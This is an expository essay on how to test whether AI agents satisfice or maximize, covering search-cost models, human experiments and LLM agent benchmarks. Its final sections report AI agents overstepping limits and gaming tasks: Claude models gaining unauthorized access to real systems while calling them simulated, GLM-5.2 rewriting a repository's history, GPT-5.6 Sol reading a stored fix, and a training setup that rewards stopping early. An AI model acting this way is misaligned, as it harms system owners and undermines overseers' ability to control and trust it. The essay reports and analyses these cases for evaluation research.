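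Tucker (2016) gives the most careful defense in *How to think about satisficing*, which separates satisficing from what he calls *motivated submaximization*. A motivated submaximizer aims for as much of a good as it can get, but takes less because something else, such as another person's rights, weighs against the best option. A satisficer, in Tucker's sense, aims only for enough, and for no further purpose. It might choose a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being over one with 9,000,001, even though nothing counts against the extra unit.

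Tucker thinks most supposed defenses of satisficing, including Slote's, defend something closer to motivated submaximization. He also thinks the main objections to satisficing fail, because critics assume that an agent must choose a better option unless some independent consideration weighs against it. Tucker replies that a reason can make a choice appropriate without making it mandatory. On the view he sketches, improvements are mandatory, other things being equal, until the agent has enough, and optional after that. He doesn't claim to have shown that this view is true, and concludes that there is no good argument yet on either side.

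His distinction is useful in a test even if the dispute remains open. Suppose an AI agent could raise its chance of success from 95 to 99 percent by reading customers' private messages, but refuses. It may want the extra success and object only to the method. The tester should offer the same improvement by a harmless method. If the agent then accepts, its first refusal was motivated submaximization.

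### Agents built to an aspiration

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a planning agent whose user specifies a range of acceptable results, called an *aspiration set*, instead of a quantity to maximize. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. The agent must keep the expected total of each measured quantity inside the set. For a single task, the set could be an expected success rate between 94 and 96 percent.

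At each step, the agent can choose any action and, if necessary, balance it with another. Suppose it is aiming for a chance of success of exactly 95 percent. The action it has chosen can lead to anything from 97 to 99 percent, depending on what the agent does later, and another action can lead to anything from 85 to 93 percent. The agent picks between the two with equal probability, then aims for 97 percent after the first or 93 percent after the second, which averages 95 percent. Dima and colleagues prove that this kind of procedure meets any achievable aspiration, provided that the agent has a correct model of a finite environment in which it never returns to an earlier state.

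An agent with a range of 94 to 96 percent won't always take a free improvement to 99 percent, because that would put it above its range. It may take the 99 percent option in some runs and a worse one in others, so a tester has to average over many runs. The upper limit also weakens Armstrong's argument, because an agent that became an ordinary maximizer of success would leave its range if it reached 99 percent.

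If the range runs from 95 percent to the highest achievable level, the agent begins as a more familiar kind of satisficer and accepts 99 percent. But its range can shrink as it works, so the upper limit may later fall below what the agent could achieve. Dima and colleagues point out that it then avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

Dima and colleagues also try to deal with extreme plans. Because many actions can satisfy the aspiration, the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. It might favor actions close to those of a trusted default policy, or avoid states from which a malfunction could make its surroundings very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against making the agent minimize these risks completely, since they want to avoid extreme optimization. Instead, the criteria make safer actions more likely in a partly random choice.

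Because the rule these agents follow is known, a tester can use them to check the free-improvement test itself. If the test classifies an agent with an upper limit of 96 percent as a maximizer, the tester probably made a mistake, perhaps by drawing a conclusion from too few runs.

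## Watch when the agent stops searching

In the tests so far, the agent mostly knew its options before it chose, whereas Simon's satisficer has to search for them. Seeing the agent stop at the first option that meets a threshold doesn't show that it is a satisficer, because a maximizer that incurs a cost for each option it inspects can stop the same way. The tester therefore has to find out what changes the threshold.

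### How a maximizer decides when to stop

Suppose an agent has many possible plans, and each plan's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent learns a plan's chance only by inspecting it. Each inspection costs a fraction k of the value of success, so if success is worth $200 and k = 0.02, an inspection costs $4. The agent can stop at any time and use the best plan it has found.

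In a lecture, Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, solves this problem by working backward from the last plan. Say the agent has inspected every plan but one, and the best so far has value r. If the last plan's value u is below r, the agent keeps the plan it had and has wasted k. If u is above r, it gains u − r. The last inspection is therefore worth making only if the average gain, with worse plans counted as zero, is at least k. The agent breaks even at the r that solves

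k = ∫ (u − r)·f(u) du, taken over all values of u above r

where f(u) is the probability density of the plans' values. This r is the agent's *reservation level*.

Suppose two plans remain. If the best so far is below r, one more inspection is worth k even if the agent stops right after it, so the agent should continue. If the best so far is above r, it will still be above r after the next inspection, and the agent will stop then. That one inspection isn't worth k, so the agent should stop now. The same argument works for any larger number of plans, so the agent uses the same r throughout.

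For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the integral equals (1 − r)²/2, which gives

r = 1 − √(2k)

The table compares this maximizer with a satisficer whose aspiration level is 0.8, assuming neither runs out of plans to inspect. The net result is the average value of the chosen plan minus the cost of all inspections.

| Cost per inspection k | Maximizer's r | Maximizer's average inspections | Maximizer's net result | Satisficer's average inspections | Satisficer's net result |
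|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.875 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.50 |

At k = 0.02, even a complete record of both searches would not distinguish the two agents. At the other costs, only the maximizer changes its threshold. The tester can also shift the maximizer's threshold by changing the value of success. If an inspection still costs $4 but success is worth $800, k falls to 0.005 and the maximizer raises its threshold to 0.9.

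### What should change the threshold

Dean lists four predictions for the maximizer's reservation level. It falls when searching costs more, rises when the options vary more around the same average, rises by as much as the options do when they all improve equally, and does not depend on the number of options.

The prediction about variation gives a clear test. If the tester narrows the plans' chances of success to between 0.25 and 0.75, the average plan is as good as before, but the maximizer's stopping level at k = 0.02 drops from 0.8 to 0.61. It then inspects between three and four plans on average. The satisficer with a fixed level of 0.8 inspects every plan on the list, because none reaches 0.8.

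The tester can also promise a bonus worth 0.1 whichever plan the agent uses. The maximizer's acceptance level, including the bonus, rises to 0.9, so it accepts the same plans as before and still needs five inspections on average. A satisficer that counts the bonus toward its aspiration level of 0.8 now accepts any plan with at least a 70 percent chance of success and needs only 3.3 inspections on average. If its aspiration level covers only the chance of success, the bonus doesn't change either agent's behavior.

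When the number of options changes, the tester should compare thresholds rather than the number of inspections. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 averages 5 inspections when plans never run out, but only 3.4 when there are five plans, because it sometimes runs out. Neither a fixed satisficer's threshold nor a cost-sensitive maximizer's depends on the number of plans, so a steady threshold fits both agents, but a threshold that rises with the number of plans counts against both.

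This holds only if the agent can go back to earlier options, which Simon's house seller usually can't do. Suppose his offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and waiting for another costs 0.02. With one offer still to come, a maximizing seller accepts anything above 0.48, the average offer minus the cost of waiting. With two to come, he accepts anything above 0.60, and he holds out for nearly 0.80 only when many remain. A tester who overlooked this could mistake his falling threshold for a satisficer's falling aspiration level.

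The agent also has to know how the values are distributed. If it doesn't, it learns from each option it sees, and being able to use that knowledge later can make it more willing to keep searching when many options remain. Planning how many options to consider can also have a cost, as in the model in *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026), where the agent's reservation levels depend on that plan. A tester can avoid most of these complications by telling the agent the distribution, keeping earlier options available and imposing a cost only for inspections.

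### A maximizer built from a language model

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches in this way for good answers from a language model. The model answers the same question repeatedly, and a second model scores each answer. The program stops when the expected improvement from another answer falls below the cost of generating it, then returns the highest-scoring answer. It is designed to maximize the best score minus the total cost.

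Like the maximizer in the earlier table, the agent searches less when searching costs more. When Wan and colleagues raised the cost per answer from 0.01 to 0.10 and then to 0.50, the average number of answers fell from 28.4 to 12.8 and then to 4.1, out of a maximum of 32. Accuracy fell less sharply, from 54.2 percent to 52.9 percent and then to 47.8 percent.

BEACON estimates how good the answers to a question will be from at least three of them, so it stops early on hopeless questions. In an illustration from the paper, three answers to "What is 2 + 2?" all score about 0.95, and the program stops. It also stops after three failed attempts at a simple proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which all score about −2, because a fourth attempt is unlikely to be much better. A satisficer that required a score of 0.9 would also stop early on the sum, but it would use all 32 attempts on the proof unless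 it lowered its aspiration level. Hopeless tasks are therefore useful in a test, provided the agent can tell early that they are hopeless.

The program also sets a higher threshold for stopping when it has more attempts left. So if an agent is still learning what its options are like, a threshold that rises with the number of options does not rule out maximizing.

### Why final choices are not enough

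A tester often sees only the agent's final choice, and Dean explains why such data can't establish satisficing. If the agent always inspects options in the same order, its choices match those of a maximizer with a suitable ranking, as in Rubinstein's result. If the order can change and the tester doesn't see it, satisficing is compatible with any choices. For example, the agent might pick A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday because both are good enough and it takes whichever it finds first.

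Satisficing therefore makes testable predictions about final choices only if the order of search is fixed. We can learn more from *provisional choices*, meaning what the agent would pick at any given moment if it had to stop searching then. In Dean's example, an observer follows someone around a shop and repeatedly asks which stereo they would buy right now.

A satisficer that searches one option at a time should switch only to better options, and it should continue while the value of its current choice is below some fixed level and stop once it reaches that level. Suppose an agent's provisional choices have values of 2, 4 and 6, and it stops there although a 10 was available. Its level must then be above 4 and no higher than 6. If in another search it goes from 2 to 6 to 8 to 10, no single level fits both searches, because it continued past 6 and 8.

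An AI agent's activity log can show which options it opened and in what order, information that most experimenters don't have about people. Provisional choices are still useful, because an agent can open a page without evaluating what is on it. But a maximizer with a reservation level also meets both conditions, so the tester has to vary the cost, the spread or the number of options as well.

### People searching through sums

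*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Students chose from lists of amounts of money written as sums, such as "four plus eight minus four". They could see every sum, but working out its value took effort. Each sum had three or seven operations, and each list had 10, 20 or 40 sums. The average sum was worth about $4, none was worth more than $35, and the students were shown a graph of the distribution.

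In the standard version, 22 students made 657 choices and were paid the value of their final selection in two randomly chosen rounds. They missed the best sum in 7 percent of rounds with ten simple sums and in 65 percent of rounds with forty complex ones.

Another 76 students took part in a version that recorded provisional choices. They could change their selection at any time, and the computer recorded it at a random moment within two minutes. Any payment depended on the selection at that moment, so they had a reason to keep the best sum they had found selected. This version produced data on 1,066 rounds.

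Of the 76 students, 68 switched to higher-value sums far more consistently than random switching would explain. Caplin and colleagues used these students' choices to estimate the reservation level in each condition, assuming that everyone in a condition had the same level apart from random variation.

| Sums in the list | Reservation level, simple sums | Reservation level, complex sums |
|---|---|---|
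| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These levels correctly described between 78 and 90 percent of the decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A rule of searching for a fixed time did worse. Students who found a high-value sum first stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took much longer. (Some AI agents do stop according to the deadline, as *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports.)

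The students stopped at thresholds, which fits both satisficing and optimal search. But their thresholds were lower for complex sums. That fits optimal search, since harder sums take more effort to inspect, but not a satisficer that wants the same amount of money whatever the task.

The rise in the estimated level with the length of the list is harder to reconcile with optimal search, because the students knew the distribution and could return to earlier sums. In the standard version, the estimated level for simple sums was $10.05 in lists of ten and $16.38 in lists of forty. A maximizer that cares only about money and effort would choose the lower level if inspecting a sum took effort worth about 32 cents, and the higher level if it took effort worth about 6 cents, but the sums were equally hard in both lists.

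Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may search too much in large sets. In everyday life, people often don't know what is available, and looking at more options teaches them what to expect. They may have kept this habit in the laboratory, where it was no use. Another possible cause is the way the experimenters identified stopping. A student who inspected all ten sums, miscalculated the best one and settled for $8 would count as having stopped searching at $8. This is more likely with a short list, so it could lower the estimates for short lists.

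The provisional-choice version also gave a maximizer a reason to lower its threshold as time passed. The later a student found a better sum, the more likely it was that the computer had already recorded the selection. When further search has only an even chance of counting, each inspection in effect costs twice as much. With this distribution, that lowers the optimal threshold by about $2.80.

Caplin and colleagues found no such decline. They looked for pairs of decisions in which a student stopped at one value but continued searching with a higher one. A fixed level rules out all such pairs, whereas a declining level rules them out only when the student stopped first and continued later. If the students had been lowering their levels, the declining-level model should have had a smaller share of violations among the pairs it applied to. Its share was 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for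 the fixed level.

There was weak evidence that the students made a different adjustment. A maximizer should have a lower aspiration level throughout the provisional-choice version than in the standard one, and the students' estimated levels were lower in four of the six conditions. The students resemble satisficers whose aspiration levels respond to their surroundings, though not always in the way that optimal search requires. Tests of AI agents could produce the same mixed result, in which an agent's threshold responds to cost as a maximizer's would but responds to the number of options in a way that a maximizer's would not.

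### Asking for the aspiration level

Caplin and colleagues had to infer the students' thresholds, but in *When and how to satisfice*, Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017) had people type theirs in. They tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski about an agent that knows the lowest and highest possible payoffs but has no probabilities for anything in between. The agent tries to minimize its maximum regret, the most it could fall short of the best available payoff.

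The agent has three strategies. It can take what it is given without deliberating. It can give up K in payoff to learn the best payoff available, which Manski calls optimizing. Or it can satisfice, which means it sets an aspiration level, gives up k to learn whether any payoff reaches it, and repeats this with a new level if it wishes. According to the theory, it should always set the level at the midpoint of the range still possible, and the number of rounds should fall as k rises.

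In the experiment, payoffs ranged from 1 to 100. If k is 10, the theory allows at most three rounds. Three rounds cost 30 and narrow the range from 99 to about 12, so the maximum regret is about 42. The agent should therefore satisfice if K is above 42 and optimize if K is below it. Its first aspiration level should be 50.5. If some payoff reaches that level, the next should be 75.25.

Each of 48 people faced 100 such problems. Their choice of strategy matched the theory in only 56 percent of cases. They declined to deliberate half the time, though under the theory this was the right choice in only 17.5 percent of problems. When optimizing was the right choice, they optimized less than 10 percent of the time. Their aspiration levels were much closer to the prediction, averaging about 0.44 times the lower limit plus 0.58 times the upper limit, when the predicted weights were 0.5 each.

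The departures from the theory weren't necessarily mistakes, since the participants earned an average of 31.8 points per problem and would have earned 24.3 by following the theory. Hey and colleagues point out that the participants may have been maximizing expected utility on the assumption that all payoffs were equally likely.

The experiment gives testers a reason to be cautious about stated aspiration levels. Manski's agent names a level in every round as part of a plan to minimize its maximum regret. An AI agent that says it is looking for a plan with at least an 80 percent chance of success could be stating a satisficer's aspiration level or a maximizer's reservation level. The tester should ask for the level again after changing the cost of searching.

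### When position looks like satisficing

A satisficer tends to choose options it sees early, so researchers sometimes treat such choices as evidence of satisficing. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents buy services for their users. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal they received. The paper concludes that the agents are "satisficing with the first acceptable offer".

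*MemoryArena* (2026) applies the same label to GPT-5-mini, which bought the first relevant moisturizer it found for $19.99. Two other models looked at more products and found a suitable one for $13.45, and the paper calls this optimizing. But a maximizer would also buy the first product if it expected further searching to cost more than it would save. A tester would have to change the cost of searching to tell which explanation is right.

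An agent may also favor a position regardless of which option is there. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 17 language models chose between two products in an online shop, with both product pages open in separate tabs. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first, and customer ratings had no detectable effect on its choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to choose the product it viewed first. Among people who saw the same pairs, the effect of order was 4 points and not statistically significant.

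When Cherep and colleagues gave both products the same price and rating, 12 of the 17 models significantly favored the one they viewed second. An agent that takes the first acceptable option would not do this. The preference could be a harmless way to break ties, since a maximizer has little reason to prefer either product. GPT-4.1 Nano's behavior is more ambiguous, because a satisficer that found every product acceptable would choose the same way.

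Statistical models can also confuse satisficing with maximizing. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, asked people in the UK to choose among bottles of wine. In their model, people consider the options in order and take the first whose utility exceeds a threshold, or the best option if none does. In a version with nine wines and the option to buy none, adding this threshold to an ordinary maximizing model raised the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data, by 186 points, which is a large improvement. But when the maximizing model already allowed people to favor certain positions on the screen, adding the threshold raised it by only 0.002. The apparent evidence of satisficing could equally reflect a preference for options on the left.

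Sandorf and colleagues also ran a version in which people revealed the options one at a time. In almost 60 percent of choices, people took the last option they had revealed while others remained hidden, as a satisficer would. But in about half of these cases, they chose to buy nothing without revealing any wines. They may have been satisfied with no wine, or may not have wanted to do the task.

Order can matter to a maximizer too, because it affects which options the agent sees before it stops. In the experiment with sums, about half the students searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were less likely to find the best sum when it was far down. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI shopping agents, which often stop after comparing a few acceptable products. Stopping early can be sensible if the first results are a fair sample, but it lets a website steer the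 agent by choosing what to show first.

The tester can separate position bias from a stopping rule by changing the quality of the first option. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 takes a first option worth 0.85 but rejects one worth 0.7, while an agent that favors the first position takes either. The tester can also have the agent inspect every option before it chooses, then shuffle the order. If position still matters when the options differ in value, the cost of search can't be the reason. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents book travel and other services, treats this as a preliminary check that a model must pass before its choices can reveal its preferences.

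### What the agent learns from looking

All these tests assume that the tester knows what an inspection tells the agent. Sato and Shirakawa (2024), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, studied search without that assumption. They began with a model by the economist Martin Weitzman in which an agent pays to open boxes of unknown value. Each box has a reservation level. The agent opens the box with the highest level first and stops when the best value found so far exceeds the levels of all the unopened boxes. Sato and Shirakawa allowed each inspection to reveal only part of a box's value.

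Suppose there are two boxes, each with a 50% chance of containing a prize worth 1 and otherwise empty. Opening a box costs 0.1, and the agent can only choose a box it has opened. If opening a box reveals exactly what it contains, a maximizer stops if the first box has a prize and otherwise opens the second, so it opens both half the time.

Now suppose that opening a box gives only a hint. One time in six, the hint proves that the box contains the prize. Otherwise, it lowers the agent's estimate of the box's value from 0.5 to 0.4. After such a hint, opening the other box offers a one-in-six chance of improving the result from 0.4 to 1. That chance is worth 0.1, exactly the cost of opening the box, so the agent is indifferent between stopping and continuing. A maximizer could therefore open both boxes anywhere from 0 to 83 percent of the time.

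Sato and Shirakawa proved that this works generally, provided that the boxes are not too different. A single arrangement of hints can make optimal every search pattern that would be optimal under some arrangement. It also leaves the agent no better off than if inspections revealed nothing.

How often an agent opens each box puts only an upper limit on its search cost. If an agent always opens one of the two boxes and opens the other 80 percent of the time, it could be a maximizer with any search cost up to 0.125. The tester therefore could not conclude that an agent ignores search costs just because it inspects equally often when the cost rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Some maximizer would also inspect equally often at both costs, if it learned different amounts from its inspections.

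To avoid this problem, the tester should make each inspection reveal an option's full value in a form the agent can't misread, such as a stated chance of success. Descriptions of products and plans are more realistic, but two agents may learn different amounts from the same description. If the tester has to use descriptions, it helps to ask the agent to estimate each option's value after reading about it, and to calculate the threshold from those estimates.

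## Check for deadlines, effort settings and false beliefs in AI agents

An AI agent may stop searching because it is about to run out of steps, not because of what it has found or what another inspection would cost. It may also spend more because its user chose a higher effort setting, or accept a cost because it doesn't think the cost is real. A tester who overlooks these causes can attribute the wrong decision rule to the agent.

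### Searching until the deadline

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang and colleagues gave seven AI agents a search tool that sometimes failed. Each question required two facts from a collection of ten paragraphs. The agent could search, look up a keyword or submit an answer, and it had eight actions in total. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection.

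After each result, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result was useful, so the agent itself never saw the question. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most rarely stopped in response. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped to answer on only 1 of 292 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 1 of 284, although it got 114 of the 284 right when the experimenters made it answer at that point.

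Continuing would be reasonable if the agents expected the tool to recover. The experimenters therefore asked three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering, so its beliefs don't explain why it kept searching.

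The original prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions. In another version, the experimenters stated the limit, showed how many actions remained and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. They also told the agents they could answer from memory. The three small models then answered more often, but when the tool was failing, they gave 51 to 79 percent of their answers on the last action. When the experimenters doubled the limit to 16, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models made about twice as many tool calls without getting more questions right.

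A maximizer could also search until the deadline if calls carried no penalty, since another search might help. The experimenters therefore deducted 0.05 points per call, with 1 point for a correct answer. A correct answer was then worth 20 calls, so R = 20. Under the acceptance rule, a maximizer makes another call only if it expects the call to raise its chance of a correct answer by at least 5 percentage points.

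The three small models still tended to answer on the last action. After subtracting the cost of calls, their scores were within about 0.01 of their scores when the prompt stated only the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted to the price, but it answered almost every question no matter how long the tool had been failing. Some models in Malenfant's game followed stated payoffs almost exactly, but each decision there needed only one comparison, while a searching agent has to compare again after every result.

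If a tester inferred these models' preferences from when they stop, the conclusion would depend on the deadline. At 0.05 points per call, an agent that answers on its eighth action has spent 0.35 points, and one that answers on its sixteenth has spent 0.75. The tester can detect this dependence by changing only the deadline.

### Comparing runs at the same step

An agent can also decide when to answer by how many actions it has taken, even if it answers before the deadline. When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, the larger Qwen3-32B answered around its sixth. It may have been responding to five useless results, or it may just have a habit of answering on the sixth action. If the tool fails from the start, both explanations predict the same behavior, because the number of useless results rises with every action.

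Zhang and colleagues compared runs of equal length to tell whether an agent stops because of a deadline or because of a streak of useless results. Suppose an agent has seen five results in each of two runs. It judged all five useless in run A and only the second useful in run B. An agent that stops after enough consecutive useless results is more likely to answer in run A, while an agent that follows only a deadline is equally likely to answer in both.

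The experimenters took the share of runs like A in which the agent answered and subtracted the same share for runs like B. They did this separately after three, four, five and six results, then took a weighted average of the differences. They left out the final action because it is the agent's last chance to answer.

The measure was also tested on simulated agents that followed known rules. An agent that always answered on its sixth action scored 0, and one that answered after five consecutive useless results scored 0.38. A simpler measure, which compared how often an agent answered after four or five failures with how often it answered after one or two, did not distinguish the two agents, scoring them 0.50 and 0.44.

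| Model | Original prompt | Limit stated | Limit and price stated | Forced to answer after five useless results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.18 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Qwen3-32B scored 0.00 when the prompt stated only the limit, which suggests that the limit determined when it stopped. When the prompt also stated a price, its stopping depended partly on its judgments. The last column gives the scores when the software running the agent leaves answering as the only available action after five useless results in a row. Those scores are positive by design, but the tester can compare the others with them.

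The negative scores are harder to interpret because they don't rule out a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level. Such an agent would answer once it had enough evidence and otherwise search until the deadline. In run B the agent has a useful result, so it may answer because it has found what it needs.

To separate the two influences, the experimenters estimated how each further useless result affected the chance of answering, while accounting for earlier useful results. For the three small models under the original prompt, each useless result lowered that chance by 1 or 2 percentage points. This counts against both a maximizer that learns the tool is broken and a satisficer that lowers its aspiration level after repeated failures, because either should become more willing to answer as failures accumulate.

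More capable agents may do better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly stopped on the evidence without prompting, although it still used all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the forced rule would have stopped it. Letting a model reason at length did not have the same effect. When the tool kept failing, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97 percent of questions with its reasoning mode on and 11 percent with it off. But with the mode on, it also answered before seeing any real result on 47 percent of questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures. A tester who saw only the early answers could easily mistake them for signs of sensitivity to cost or a low aspiration level.

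The same-step comparison can also miss agents that give up late. An agent that gives up after seven consecutive useless results scores zero if it has only eight actions, because the measure doesn't cover the step at which it gives up. The tester should therefore make the search long enough for a patient agent to give up.

### One model, several effort settings

Many AI models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that changes how much computation they use. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared settings on eight models and four sets of tasks, from competition mathematics to software repair. On the tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, even though the lowest was sufficient. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for software repairs rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it made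 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7.

Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that the model adapts to the task. A maximizer facing higher stakes would instead increase its spending by a percentage that depends on the task's difficulty. In the running example it spends h·ln(R/h), so doubling the stakes R adds about 0.69·h at any difficulty h where it attempts the task. If R rises from 20 to 40, spending increases by 13 percent at h = 0.1, 23 percent at h = 1 and 50 percent at h = 5.

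A satisficer whose aspiration level rises from 95 to 97.5 percent does 23 percent more work on tasks of every difficulty. So if a higher effort setting multiplies an agent's work by the same factor at every difficulty, the agent could be a satisficer whose standard rises with the setting, or a model that has learned to do more work whenever the setting is high. To tell these apart, the tester can give the agent a reliable way to check its work. Once the work passes, the chance of success is practically 100 percent, and neither a satisficer nor a cost-sensitive maximizer has a reason to continue.

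In practice, the multiplier varies with the kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost rose about 4.5-fold on the software repairs but only 2.5-fold on command-line tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports a much weaker effect in two models, whose reasoning on arithmetic problems stayed almost the same length at every setting. It describes the setting as an upper limit on how much a model may write. The arithmetic problems were much simpler than the software repairs, so the multiplier and the upper limit may each be the right description for the tasks they were based on.

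An agent's apparent tradeoff rate can also change with its effort setting. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, found diminishing returns at higher settings in every model family they could check. Raising GPT-5.5 from its high to its extra-high setting improved its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions by only 0.3 percentage points, while their efficiency scores imply that it generated about 70 percent more text. A tester who knew only about this step might conclude that GPT-5.5 would generate almost any amount of text to succeed, even though the user had chosen the setting.

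The lowest effort setting isn't always the cheapest. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning turned off, which made running without reasoning 4.6 times as expensive. A tester who counted only the model's reasoning text would have recorded a saving, so testers should count the cost of the whole run and repeat the test at several settings.

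### Prices from training

Developers often create effort settings by penalizing a model for each token it uses during reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training favors the attempts that score higher. Thinking Machines, for example, trained its Inkling model by varying the effort level in the instructions together with the penalty per token. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty proportional to length. Attempts that exhaust the token budget also get no credit for a correct answer, so the Beam model learned under both a length penalty and a deadline.

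With a proportional penalty, the training score has the form V·p − λ·c, which is what a cost-sensitive maximizer maximizes. Training may produce a model that behaves this way on similar tasks. Its tradeoff rate would then depend on the λ its developers chose, which may differ between effort settings.

The training method in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lowers the penalty per token exponentially as the effort setting rises, and the report's simplified model predicts that the preferred length of reasoning then rises linearly. Likewise, in the running example, if each step up in effort halves the penalty, R doubles and the maximizer's spending rises by the same 0.69·h each time.

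DeepSeek's penalty also has a cap, after which more tokens don't increase it. This resembles the earlier agent whose dislike of cost levels off. If the model has learned to respond to the cap, its behavior on short tasks could suggest a moderate tradeoff rate that disappears on very long ones.

Other training methods penalize token use only under certain conditions. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 penalized it for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. Such a model has a reason to save tokens near the budget but little reason to do so far below it. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) makes part of the reward for a correct answer proportional to the share of the budget that remains. Using one unit of a budget of ten therefore lowers the reward twice as much as using one unit of a budget of twenty.

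A model can learn to reason less even without a penalty per token. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) describes training a model to answer several problems in order within one shared limit. Suppose unnecessary reasoning stops the model from finishing one of five problems, and it would have had a 60 percent chance of getting that problem right. The unnecessary reasoning then lowers its expected reward by 0.6/5 = 0.12 of the maximum. If there is room to finish all five anyway, the same reasoning doesn't lower the reward.

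Some penalties encourage a model to give up. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that if training only penalizes going over budget, a controller that decides when reasoning should end can avoid the penalty by stopping on questions it hasn't solved. Its method therefore also penalizes wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. Without this second penalty, an agent might stop early and look easily satisfied when it had only learned to avoid the first.

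The tester can check whether a measured rate reflects more than training on token prices by keeping the effort setting fixed and varying the price of something else, such as paid database queries. If the agent buys the same amount at every price, its sparing use of tokens is probably a narrow habit. The tester should also vary the effort setting while keeping the stated prices fixed, because a rate that changes with the setting can't be a stable property of the model.

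### Side effects without a price

Training a model to save tokens gives it no direct reason to avoid other undesirable effects. Sun and colleagues describe GLM-5.2 cleaning up a software repository. At its highest effort setting, the model did more checking than at a lower setting, but it also rewrote the repository's history, the record of earlier versions. This removed a saved change that the task required it to keep, so the run failed, while the lower-effort run passed. Each setting was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. But rewriting history can take very few tokens, so a penalty per token would do little to discourage it.

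Higher effort can also change how an agent succeeds. In the original version of the software repair tasks, some repositories contained the correct fix in their history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. Some of the success that seemed to come from extra computation therefore probably came from reading the fix. A tester who calculates a price per percentage point should check how the agent gained the extra points.

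### Costs that the agent thinks are unreal

An agent that thinks a cost is unreal has no reason to avoid it, whatever its decision rule. If a maximizer believes that a cost c is real with probability q, and would otherwise be zero, its acceptance rule becomes

q·c ≤ R·Δp

With R = 20, an agent that is certain the cost is real accepts a cost of at most 1 unit to raise its chance of success by five percentage points. If it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the cost is real, it accepts up to 100 units. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but a tester who assumed it was certain in the second case would overestimate its R a hundredfold.

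An agent's own statements are weak evidence of what it believes. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. They often described their surroundings as simulated, and Anthropic had at first taken this to be what they believed. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic found that they tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the surroundings were real, and concluded that it had relied too much on their statements.

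One of its methods would also help interpret a tradeoff test. Investigators went back to a point in the record, changed the evidence in front of the model and ran the model again. If an agent accepts a cost because it doesn't believe the cost is real, stronger evidence that it is real should make the agent refuse. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

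If an agent ignores possible harm until it is certain the harm is real, and then stops, that is weak evidence that it was weighing expected costs. When the probability q that the harm is real rises from 50 to 100 percent, the expected cost only doubles, so a maximizer won't change its decision unless the expected cost was already fairly close to its limit. The agent may instead be following a rule against harming systems it knows to be real. A tester can distinguish these explanations by varying the size of the cost as well as the strength of the evidence, because a maximizer should refuse a large enough cost even when it has considerable doubt that the cost is real.

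The investigators also showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This suggests that the original model could have read the evidence correctly, and that its reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. A tester can also use fresh copies to check whether the evidence is clear enough before relying on the agent's response to it.

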